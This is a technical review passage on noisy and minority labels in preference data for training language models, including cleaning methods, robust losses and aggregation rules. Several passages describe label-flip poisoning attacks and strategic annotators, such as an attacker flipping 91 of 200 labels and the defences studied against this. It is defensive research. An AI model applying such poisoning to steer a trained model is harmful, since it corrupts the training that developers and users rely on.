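A person checking a label can look things up, but a reward model can only compare the label with patterns it has already learned. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used both people and reward models to select 26 million comparisons from a collection of 40 million.

The researchers began with about a million pairs. Human annotators verified some of them under a strict protocol, which required them to check factual claims with a search engine and had an AI model run any code. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from AI judges and tested it on the human-verified pairs. For each mistake it made, they retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs, which AI judges then labelled with similar human-verified examples in their prompts. The researchers ran this cycle eight times.

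An automated process handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs. It kept a pair if the existing label matched the reward model's prediction. If the two differed, AI judges reconsidered the label, again using human examples. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check.

Human work accounted for most of the benefit in the first cycle. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues say could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar human-verified examples added 0.9 points to the gain from AI judges alone.

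The information and tools available to the human annotators mattered as much as their judgement. The starting reward model scored 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their filtering raised the score to 71.4. Notes on what a good answer would need raised it to 72.1, and the full protocol with search and other tools raised it to 74.2.

These results suggest that many bad labels are factual errors that a careful person can find, but not from the responses alone. They are weaker evidence about matters of taste. The AI-written notes recorded how controversial each pair was, and the protocol had guidelines for different levels of controversy, but each pair still ended up with a single label.

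### Does cleaning improve the trained model?

Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, including HelpSteer2 and the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They used DPO to train Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset and scored the resulting models' responses with a separate reward model. The table covers the methods that judge labels by AI models' scores. Each method either removed the labels it flagged or flipped them, so that the response labelled worse was now labelled better.

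| Method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest margins, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Smallest margins, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All of six reward models disagree, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
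| All of six reward models disagree, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Most of six reward models disagree, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models disagree, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

The best method removed a label when at least four of six public reward models disagreed with it. It was the only one of the 13 methods that improved the score on every dataset. Overall, cleaning lowered the score in 30 of 52 cases, so a developer who picks a method without testing it could easily make the model worse.

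The results for PKU-SafeRLHF are hard to explain by label quality. The third "remove" row deletes labels that all six reward models disagree with, and the fourth deletes labels that most of them disagree with, so the fourth deletes everything the third does and more. Yet deleting the smaller set cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while deleting the larger one raised it to 8.48. Training runs may vary a lot, and the main results include no estimate of that variation.

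The best method also improved the score in most tests with other training algorithms, but the results varied more with other base models. The method lowered the score on HelpSteer2 for three of the four other models. The public release of HelpSteer2 already excluded pairs with high disagreement, so perhaps there was less to gain from further cleaning.

Removing flagged labels scored higher than flipping them in 16 of 20 comparisons. If label errors were the only problem, flipping should work better whenever more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. For example, if 600 of 1,000 flagged labels are wrong, keeping them leaves 200 more wrong labels than right ones, removing them brings that difference to zero, and flipping them leaves 200 more right labels than wrong ones.

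Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels most of the reward models disagreed with, and found a reason why flipping labels worked poorly. Many of the pairs had bad prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses were generic or contained made-up information, so the model learned little from preferring either one. Some of the flagged labels were correct to begin with.

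Flipping worked for Liu and colleagues, who took discarded pairs in which human-guided checks had favoured the response labelled worse, reversed the labels and added the pairs to the training data. The average benchmark score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The most likely reason for the difference is that their checks identified wrong labels more accurately.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that they had no ground truth, so they can't say how many of the removed labels were wrong. The scores can't show this either. The six reward models came from the top of a public leaderboard, and another reward model scored the results. If all seven give higher scores to responses that suit mainstream tastes, removing labels from people with other tastes would look like an improvement.

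### Error or minority preference?

The share of surprising labels that are sincere depends on how many people hold the minority view. Suppose annotators click the wrong response 2 per cent of the time, and a developer removes every label for A from a pair where most people prefer B.

| People who prefer B | Labels for A | Share of those labels that are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.6% | 84% |
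| 99% | 3.0% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 2.1% | 5% |

If one person in 1,000 prefers A, almost all of the removed labels for A are mistakes, but if one person in ten does, more than four in five are sincere. With only one label per pair, the developer doesn't know which case applies.

Combining several people's labels into one majority label has a similar effect to filtering. If 90 per cent of annotators prefer answer B to answer A, the majority label from five of them will be B about 99 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on these majority labels learns a reward gap of about 4.8 between the two answers, instead of the 2.2 it would learn from the individual labels. With β = 1 and a reference policy that writes both answers equally often, the trained policy writes A 0.9 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

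The developer could instead leave out the whole pair, as in the public release of HelpSteer2. This avoids a false consensus, but the reward model must then generalize from less divisive responses to score divisive ones.

The table shows what a developer could expect to learn about the cause of a surprising label by asking the annotator again, asking for a reason, and looking at their other labels.

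| Cause | Same pair again | Stated reason | The person's other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclick | Answer usually changes | Contradicts the label | No pattern |
| Misread response | Mistake may recur | Reveals the misreading | Usually no pattern |
| No settled view | Answer may change | Made up on the spot | No pattern |
| Minority preference | Answer stays the same | Fits the label | Similar choices on related prompts |
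| Strategic label | Answer stays the same | May be false | Similar choices on related prompts |

Repeating a question separates the first and third causes from the last two, and asking annotators for their reasons reveals most misreadings. But none of the three checks reliably distinguishes a minority preference from a strategic label. The annotator who advises repaying debt for religious reasons and the campaigner against share-dealing would both answer consistently, favour one side on related prompts and give a plausible explanation.

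Linking a person's labels requires only an anonymous identifier. Demographic information is a poor substitute. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were. Annotators who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings on average, while more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27 per cent. Someone's age or politics is therefore little help in judging whether their unusual rating is sincere.

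### Who remains after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms ratings to test what happens when a developer keeps only consistent annotators. They split the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half at the median of an inconsistency measure. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five people from everyone, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half, and took the majority's verdict. They counted a rating above 50 out of 100 as a vote that the prompt was harmful.

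The main text reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The appendix gives 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts, or 11 per cent, and 11 prompts when only the less consistent half of the annotators judged. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent of 150, so the main figure may combine them. Li and colleagues built the dataset mostly from borderline prompts, where a small change in the group of annotators can reverse the majority, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary prompts.

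The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the groups are the same size, the overall average lies halfway between them, so dropping the less consistent half raises the average rating by about 6.6 points rather than the full 13.19.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, and that weighting everyone equally biases the result towards leniency. But their measure of inconsistency allows another explanation. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, rather than repeating questions, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with the variation across random groups of prompts.

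By this measure, someone who rates every prompt about child harm close to 100 is very consistent, while someone who gives a mild prompt 30 and a serious one 95 is less consistent, even if both ratings are stable and carefully considered. Li and colleagues generated prompts at 11 levels of harm, so prompts on one theme could deserve very different ratings. The filter may therefore favour people who condemn a whole subject over people who distinguish between milder and more serious prompts within it.

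A developer might not notice such a shift by checking the mix of annotators after filtering. Consistency is almost unrelated to age, politics and other traits, so the remaining half could look much like the original group and still be stricter. To see the change, the developer would have to compare the verdicts before and after filtering and read the prompts on which they differ.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to inconsistent annotators' labels as a milder option than excluding those annotators. They leave open whether either approach would improve a reward model. Testing that would require people, including those whose labels the filter had removed, to judge the resulting model's responses.

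## Can a training objective tolerate outliers without removing them?

A developer can keep the whole dataset and change the loss so that outliers do less damage. In one experiment, a model trained this way with 40 per cent of its labels flipped scored as well as one trained on clean labels. But these losses can't distinguish errors from minority preferences. If nine people in ten prefer a response, several of these losses train the model to predict that everyone does.

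### Levels of protection

A loss has bounded influence if it limits how hard any one label can pull on the scores. The ordinary loss already has this property, because a label's weight, σ(−m), can't exceed 1. Some methods lower this limit.

A loss is unbiased under a known flip rate if its average over random label flips equals the loss on clean labels. A single flipped label may still influence training as much as it would under the uncorrected loss, or more, but with enough data the correct labels offset its effect.

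A redescending loss protects against individual outlier labels. As a label contradicts the model more strongly, its influence on training falls to zero.

### Label smoothing

Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the loss on a label as recorded, and L(−m) for the loss if someone had flipped it. Label smoothing treats every label as slightly doubtful by mixing the two:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

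Differentiating gives each label a weight of σ(−m) − ε, so a surprising label has slightly less influence than before. The weight reaches zero when the model gives the label a probability of 1 − ε. Beyond that point, the label shrinks the gap. With ε = 0.1, even 100 unanimous votes produce a gap of only 2.2.

This makes the fitted gap much more stable for lopsided pairs. When one vote in 100 switches, changing a 99:1 split to 98:2, the gap moves by 0.08 instead of 0.70.

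However, smoothing doesn't undo the effect of flipped labels. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer B, and random flips reduce B's share of the labels to 82 per cent. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces the learned preference further, to 76 per cent. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes this bias and proposes a loss that removes it.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

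Their method, robust DPO, subtracts the flipped loss instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Let m be the margin of the correct label. With probability 1 − ε the developer sees that label and calculates the loss as above. With probability ε the developer sees the flipped label, and L(m) and L(−m) swap places. The average of the numerator is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(m)-\varepsilon L(-m)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(-m)-\varepsilon L(m)\big]=(1-2\varepsilon)\,L(m)$$

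The terms in L(−m) cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L(m), the loss on the clean label. In the example, the loss corrects the observed share of 82 per cent back to 90 per cent, since (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9.

A label's weight is now σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is more than in DPO for every label, including the flipped ones. The extra weight is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 2 at 40 per cent and 24.5 at 49 per cent. Near one half, the correct and flipped labels have large, almost equal effects in opposite directions, and training has to find the small difference between them. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on the error that grows as 1/(1 − 2ε), so at 49 per cent a developer would need about 2,500 times as many labels as with clean data for the same guarantee. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

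The extra weight also never shrinks. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling at a steady rate as the gap widens and eventually becomes negative, with no lower bound. Training therefore depends on stopping early or restricting the scores, and the proof assumes bounded parameters.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier to pick the better of two continuations, kept only pairs with a clear winner, and flipped 40 per cent of the training labels at random. The table shows the trained models' average scores from the classifier, where the best possible score is about 1.

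| Training | DPO | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss, flipped labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, flipped labels | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Robust loss, flipped labels | 0.99 | 0.94 |

These flips were the kind that the method assumes, but in real data the flip rate is unknown, and some labels are more likely to be wrong than others. On Anthropic's comparisons, the researchers tried flip rates from 10 to 40 per cent and got the best results with the lowest, so a lower one might have worked better. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for DPO and 39 per cent for label smoothing.

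### Giving each label its own correction

Robust DPO applies the same correction everywhere. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume instead that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Their method, R³M, adds a correction δ to the margin of each label and charges a price λ for using it:

$$-\log\sigma(m+\delta)+\lambda|\delta|$$

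A positive correction lets the model account for a surprising label without changing its scores. Raising δ slightly lowers the first term at a rate of σ(−(m + δ)) and raises the second at a rate of λ. It is therefore worth raising δ until the two rates are equal, which happens when m + δ = log(1/λ − 1). If the margin is already above that value, the best correction is zero. This gives

$$\delta=\max\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-m,\ 0\}$$

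which matches the update rule in the paper. With λ = 0.7 the threshold is −0.85, so R³M corrects only labels to which the model gives less than a 30 per cent chance. A label with a margin of −5 gets a correction of 4.15.

Substituting R³M's correction into the gradient gives every corrected label a weight of exactly λ, so a label's weight is the smaller of σ(−m) and λ. This lowers the upper limit on the weight from 1 to λ, but the weight doesn't decrease as the label contradicts the scores more strongly.

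Lowering the limit may not make a lopsided pair more stable. With λ = 0.7, moving from a 99:1 split to 98:2 still shifts the gap by 0.71. The dissenting label has less influence, but the gap settles at 4.9 instead of 4.6, and at that wider gap the other 99 labels counteract it less.

The theory behind R³M also doesn't show that it improves on ordinary training, so evidence for any advantage must come from the experiments. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the error in the learned rewards falls as the data grow, provided that outliers make up a shrinking share of the labels. But their theorem sets λ = 1/n in a loss averaged over n labels. Increasing a correction then lowers the average loss at a rate of at most σ(−m)/n, which is always less than the rate at which the penalty grows, 1/n. Every correction therefore stays at zero, and the method reduces to ordinary training.

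Some of these used simulated robots, with known rewards and three kinds of simulated mistake. R³M beat the ordinary loss in almost every case, though often by less than the variation between runs. The hardest test flipped the labels on the pairs with the clearest winners. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a running robot called HalfCheetah trained with the ordinary loss earned 9 per cent of what it could earn with the true rewards. R³M raised this to 21 per cent, which is still very poor.

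Bukharin and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts, without adding any errors. An AI judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared the resulting responses with the starting model's on 800 prompts.

| Method | Dialogue win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after filtering out low margins | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R³M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

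With 800 prompts, gains of four points over DPO are close to what chance could produce. Filtering out labels with low margins helped on summaries but hurt on dialogue, while R³M did better than DPO on both. R³M corrected 1.2 per cent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 per cent of the summary labels. Claude agreed with the corrected labels less often than with the others.

### Letting extreme labels fade out

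Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that limiting a label's influence isn't enough when a fifth or more of the labels may be wrong. Ordinary training minimises the KL divergence between the labels and the model's predictions, which is highly sensitive to outliers. Their method, Hölder-DPO, instead uses a Hölder divergence, which multiplies a flipped label's influence by σ(m)^γ. Here σ(m) is the probability the model gives the label, and the developer chooses γ. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

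At a margin of −5, the ordinary weight is 0.993. With γ = 1, the extra factor of 0.0067 reduces the weight to about 0.007. The next table compares the methods, leaving out the factor β.

| Margin | Ordinary | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | R³M, λ = 0.7 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
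| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 1.118 | 0.70 | 0.007 |

Hölder-DPO gives the most weight to labels the model is unsure about. Like RE-PO, it can therefore discount a correct label when the model is confidently wrong.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on OASST1, a multilingual collection of conversations, after flipping 40 per cent of the training labels, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. With an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, the win rate was 63.1 per cent for Hölder-DPO, 58.0 per cent for DPO and 57.4 per cent for robust DPO. The ranking was the same with a 12-billion-parameter model. Robust DPO did no better than DPO even though the flips were random, so its near-perfect score on film reviews may not carry over to other tasks.

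### Finding flipped labels and estimating noise

A model that ignores flipped labels should give them a low probability, so Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to find them. They first estimate the share of flipped labels. If q is the probability that the model gives to each label, their estimator simplifies to

$$\hat\varepsilon = 1-\frac{\text{mean}(q)\times\text{mean}(q^{\gamma})}{\text{mean}(q^{1+\gamma})}$$

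If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label 0, all three averages equal the share of correct labels, and the formula gives exactly the share of flipped labels. The method flags that share of the dataset, starting with the least probable labels.

The researchers tested this on film reviews with 40 per cent of labels flipped. The last column follows from the other two results.

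| γ | Estimated share flipped | Flagged labels that were flipped | Flipped labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

Fujisawa and colleagues use γ = 2 by default. At that setting, almost all the labels their method flagged were wrong, but it missed nearly half of the flipped ones. A developer would need to know the true error rate to choose a better value. Detection was almost perfect on a cleaned version of Anthropic's dialogues, but GPT-4 had written the preferred responses in that dataset. A model could learn to recognise GPT-4's writing, which would make flipped labels easy to spot.

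The method estimated that about 25 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's original comparisons, with no added flips, were noise. Removing the labels it flagged improved the win rate of every training method the researchers tried. Ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

The estimate that a quarter of the labels are noise could reflect disagreement between annotators as well as mistakes. Suppose a dataset contains no errors, but a quarter of its labels come from people whose taste is the opposite of everyone else's. A model that learns only the majority's taste would give those labels a probability near 0, and the formula would again return 25 per cent. R³M corrected only 1.2 per cent of the labels in the collection that produced the estimate, so the amount of "noise" found depends heavily on the method and its settings.

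The method also assumes that a model trained on clean data would assign flipped labels a probability near zero. This is reasonable when one response is clearly better. But if 70 per cent of people prefer B to A, a flipped vote for B is recorded as a vote for A, and the correct model would assign that label a probability of 30 per cent.

Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the flagged examples. Many involved harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse, but both responses provided information. Annotators had no good response to choose, so their rankings were inconsistent. Removing such pairs may well help training, but some of the labels may only look wrong because this dataset mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

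### Other losses that discount surprising labels

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier method is redescending. Their list includes distributionally robust DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024). This method comes from a branch of optimisation that prepares for data whose distribution differs from the one a developer wants. Fujisawa and colleagues give its loss as

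$$-\beta'\log\ \text{mean}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

where β′ controls how strongly the method reweights the labels. Differentiating this formula gives each label a weight proportional to σ(m)^{1/β′} σ(−m), which does fall to zero for extreme contradictions. With β′ = 1 it has the same extra factor as Hölder-DPO with γ = 1. By this calculation the claim is wrong, at least for the loss as printed. The method also beat DPO on the OASST1 data, with a win rate of 60.6 per cent for the smaller model.

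KTO, which trains on single responses marked good or bad, has a similar property. It weights each label by σ(u)σ(−u), where u is the input to the sigmoid in its loss and is scaled by β. This weight is small whenever u is far from zero. *KTO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, presents this as a way to avoid fitting mislabelled examples. It also warns that training may ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and suggests a lower β and more passes through the data.

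According to a theorem in the paper, when annotators' preferences contradict each other, a KTO update raises the probability of the majority's choice relative to the minority's, provided that training gives equal importance to good and bad labels. This applies to cases like the earlier one with a lopsided reference policy, where 90 per cent of annotators preferred B but training with β = 1 still left A ahead by 11 to 1.

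This comparison is uneven, because DPO also moves towards the majority. In the example, it cuts the odds in favour of A from 99 to 1 down to 11 to 1. The main difference is that DPO stops when the scores match the votes, whereas KTO has no such stopping point. In KTO, a good label and a bad label for the same response have equal weights at every score, so the policy keeps moving towards the larger group's preference. A split of 51 to 49 would move the policy in the same direction as a split of 99 to 1, only more slowly.

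The KTO paper acknowledges that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. In its experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Bukharin and colleagues, however, measured a dialogue win rate of only 36 per cent for KTO. Training settings may explain the difference, since KTO works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO's.

### What a guarantee against contamination promises

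Some methods have a guarantee that holds whatever the bad labels look like. The usual starting point is Huber's contamination model, in which a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the process the method assumes and the rest can come from anywhere. Mandal and colleagues use a harsher version, in which an attacker sees the data before choosing which rows to change.

They estimate the rewards by trimmed likelihood. The method fits a reward model, sets aside the fraction ε of labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability, refits to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Their limits on how much worse the trained policy can be, described earlier, depend on this fit.

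No guarantee of this kind can rule out every effect of the bad labels. Suppose 52 per cent of the labels on a pair favour B and up to 10 per cent of labels could be bad. The share of good labels favouring B could then be as low as 47 per cent, if the bad 10 per cent all favour B, or as high as 58 per cent, if they all favour A. Collecting more labels with the same problem can't settle which response is better. With random flips at a known rate, by contrast, the observed share determines the true one.

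The guarantee also requires a single true reward function, and everything that departs from it counts as contamination. If the true rewards are those of the majority, the preferences of a small enough minority count as contamination too, and the theorem implies that they will have little effect on the policy.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study a newer defence for policies that depend on a fixed set of features. For these policies, flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed amount, which depends on how different the two responses are, not on which one the annotator chose. The developer assumes that an attacker flipped at most K labels and removes the K pairs that could do the most damage if flipped, regardless of how surprising their labels are. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

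The researchers flipped 30 per cent of 160,000 comparisons and measured how far the trained policy was from one trained on clean data. When the attack targeted the most damaging pairs, removing pairs cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This was an easy case, because the defence removes the pairs that such an attacker chooses. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, the researchers also added a penalty on moving away from the reference. The distance was 0.130 with the penalty alone, and removing pairs as well reduced it only to 0.118.

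This defence doesn't single out people who disagree with the majority, but it discards the pairs whose two responses differ most, which can be the most informative. Yang and colleagues found that when fewer labels were flipped, losing good data could hurt more than the defence helped. They mostly tested simple policies built on sentence features rather than full language models.

### When the outliers are a minority

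Most of these methods assume that correct labels all follow one ranking. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of annotators prefer B, 10 per cent prefer A, and none of their labels are errors. The table shows what each method would learn from unlimited labels on this pair, with no penalty on large scores.

| Method | Learned preference for B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 90% | 2.20 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 82% | 1.52 |
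| R³M, λ = 0.7 | 92% | 2.47 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 100% | No limit |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 100% | No limit |
| Distributionally robust DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% | No limit |
| KTO | 100% | No limit |
| Trimmed likelihood, ε = 0.1 | 100% | No limit |

The two results for Hölder-DPO follow from Fujisawa and colleagues' training formula, which gives each label a weight proportional to σ(m)^γ σ(−m)². With γ = 1, the loss is equivalent to the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the label, and the best fit is the true share of votes. With γ = 2, the default, a vote for A and a vote for B have the same weight at every gap, so the gap grows until training stops. Redescending influence therefore erases the minority at the default setting, but not at γ = 1.

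Even with γ = 1, the model may not learn the minority's preference in practice. If it already gives B a 99.9 per cent chance, the 10 per cent of labels favouring A should bring this down to 90 per cent. But the combined gradient from those labels is hundreds of times smaller than under the ordinary loss, so training may end long before they have much effect.

If everyone prefers B and one label in ten is a random error, then 100 per cent is the right answer, and methods that give it work as intended. But the labels would be the same if the dissenting ones reflected real preferences. A loss that uses only the labels cannot give the right answer in both cases, so choosing a loss means deciding in advance whether dissenting labels are errors or real preferences.

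These methods also depend on which labels are in the majority on each topic. In the earlier inheritance example, an attacker who changes 91 of 200 labels leaves 89 votes for the cautious answer and 111 for the bold one. A model trained with the ordinary loss learns a slight preference for the bold answer. Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 treats the 89 honest votes as outliers and keeps widening the gap in the attacker's favour. When two misclicks are the only labels on an obscure investment product, no other labels directly contradict them, so a redescending loss is unlikely to discount them much.

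A developer may not notice that a minority's preferences have stopped influencing the model, because the minority's labels are still in the dataset and the average score may have improved. Listing the labels with the lowest weights would help reveal this. If many of them come from the same few people, or favour the same kind of response, they probably aren't random errors, and someone should read them before the model is released.

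## Would another rule for combining preferences resist outliers better?

Some aggregation rules, which combine many people's judgements into one result, resist outliers better than ordinary preference training does. For example, a few extreme scores usually have little effect on a median. But rules that limit a small group's influence also tend to disregard what that group stands to lose, and rules that protect small groups can let a few people decide the result for everyone.

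### Means and medians

In the earlier example of five people who scored a response 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0, the last person pulled the mean down to 3.2. The median, or middle score, is 4, and would still be 4 if that person had given a 3.

Statisticians compare estimates by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must change to push the estimate as far as they like. On a scale without limits, one extreme score can move the mean anywhere, so the mean's breakdown point is one in five here and approaches zero as more people take part. The median's breakdown point is three in five here and about half in a large group. But on a scale from 0 to 4, one person in five can move the mean by at most 0.8.

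The median would be 4 whatever the fifth person's reason for giving a 0, even if only that person noticed that the response recommends a lethal dose of medicine.

A median also gives people less reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people choose how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The mean is 5.2 and the median is 5. The person who wants 7 can raise the mean to 5.8 by answering 10, but the median stays at 5. If she answers 3, the median falls to 4, which is further from what she wants. She can't do better than answering honestly, provided everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal.

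In a comparison, each vote is for A or B, so the median vote is just the majority's choice. To use a median in any other way, a developer first has to estimate scores for each annotator separately.

### The cost of removing the incentive to lie

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It assumes that each annotator values a response by a weighted sum of its features and may misreport by labeling as if she had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy she likes better by misreporting, whatever the others do. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value across annotators.

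In one of their examples, two annotators judge responses by two features, which we can call detail and warmth. The first annotator values only detail and the second only warmth. Response A has 0.5 of each feature, while response B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. A is worth 0.5 to each annotator, a total of 1, and B is worth 0.75 in total, so a method that maximises the total picks A. If the first annotator labels as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to her. Its total falls to 0.5, and the method picks B, which she prefers.

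Annotators can also exaggerate how much they care, though not in a single comparison. A reward model fitted to many comparisons from one person estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently that person chooses, so someone who always picks the more detailed response seems to care about detail more than someone who picks it seven times in ten. In another of the paper's examples, a single dishonest annotator reduces the average value to almost nothing by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The honest annotators each care only mildly, so her claim outweighs all of theirs combined.

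Completely removing the incentive to misreport preferences can make the results much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. With 100 annotators, that is 1 per cent. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible winners must always follow the same voter.

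Following a randomly chosen annotator is strategyproof, but it doesn't avoid the problem. A hundred annotators might each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to that annotator and almost nothing to anyone else, but all value the same second choice at almost 1. Random choice would then produce an average value of about 0.01, while the shared second choice would produce almost 1.

The researchers avoid this result by assuming more about the responses. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), fits feature weights to each annotator's comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the weights are uncertain, it picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across all sets of medians that fit the data.

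The key assumption is that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. If the weights are also known exactly, the best policy maximizes each feature with a positive median weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one. Only the direction of each person's preference matters, so exaggerating its strength has no effect. In real responses, features can't always be set independently, since a two-sentence answer can't contain a page of detail.

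With limited data, an annotator can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each annotator judges more pairs. The limit on the lost value includes a term proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. If the number of annotators doubles, each has to judge four times as many pairs to keep this term constant.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their method's policy approaches the best one as the number of annotators and comparisons grows. But their proof relies on the median weight approaching the mean, which may not happen when preferences are lopsided. If 90 per cent of annotators give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 10 per cent give it −1, the mean is −0.01, so the policy with the highest average value avoids the feature. The median stays at 0.1 however many people take part, so the method maximises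 the feature even though the minority has more at stake.

### Putting the worst-off group first

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is based on the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The method sorts annotators into a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward model. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts her labels, retrains each model on its own annotators' labels, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the policy in rounds. In each round, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score and updates the policy to raise that score, with the usual KL penalty.

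They first trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for two simulated groups. One group, with 80 per cent of the annotators, preferred positive reviews, and the other preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy's reviews were positive and short.

A larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter language model Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. After four rounds, the method had sorted every annotator into the correct group. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices but only 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

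The table shows how often GPT-4 chose each trained policy's responses over the original model's, judging first by group A's preferences and then by group B's. Group B is the minority in the last row.

| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
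| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The max-min policies did much better for group B than the policies in the last row. But the annotators the method sorted appear to have come equally from both groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and five of the six gains over it are below three points. Each test also used only 50 prompts. So the experiment doesn't show that the method can find and protect a group that supplies one annotator in eleven.

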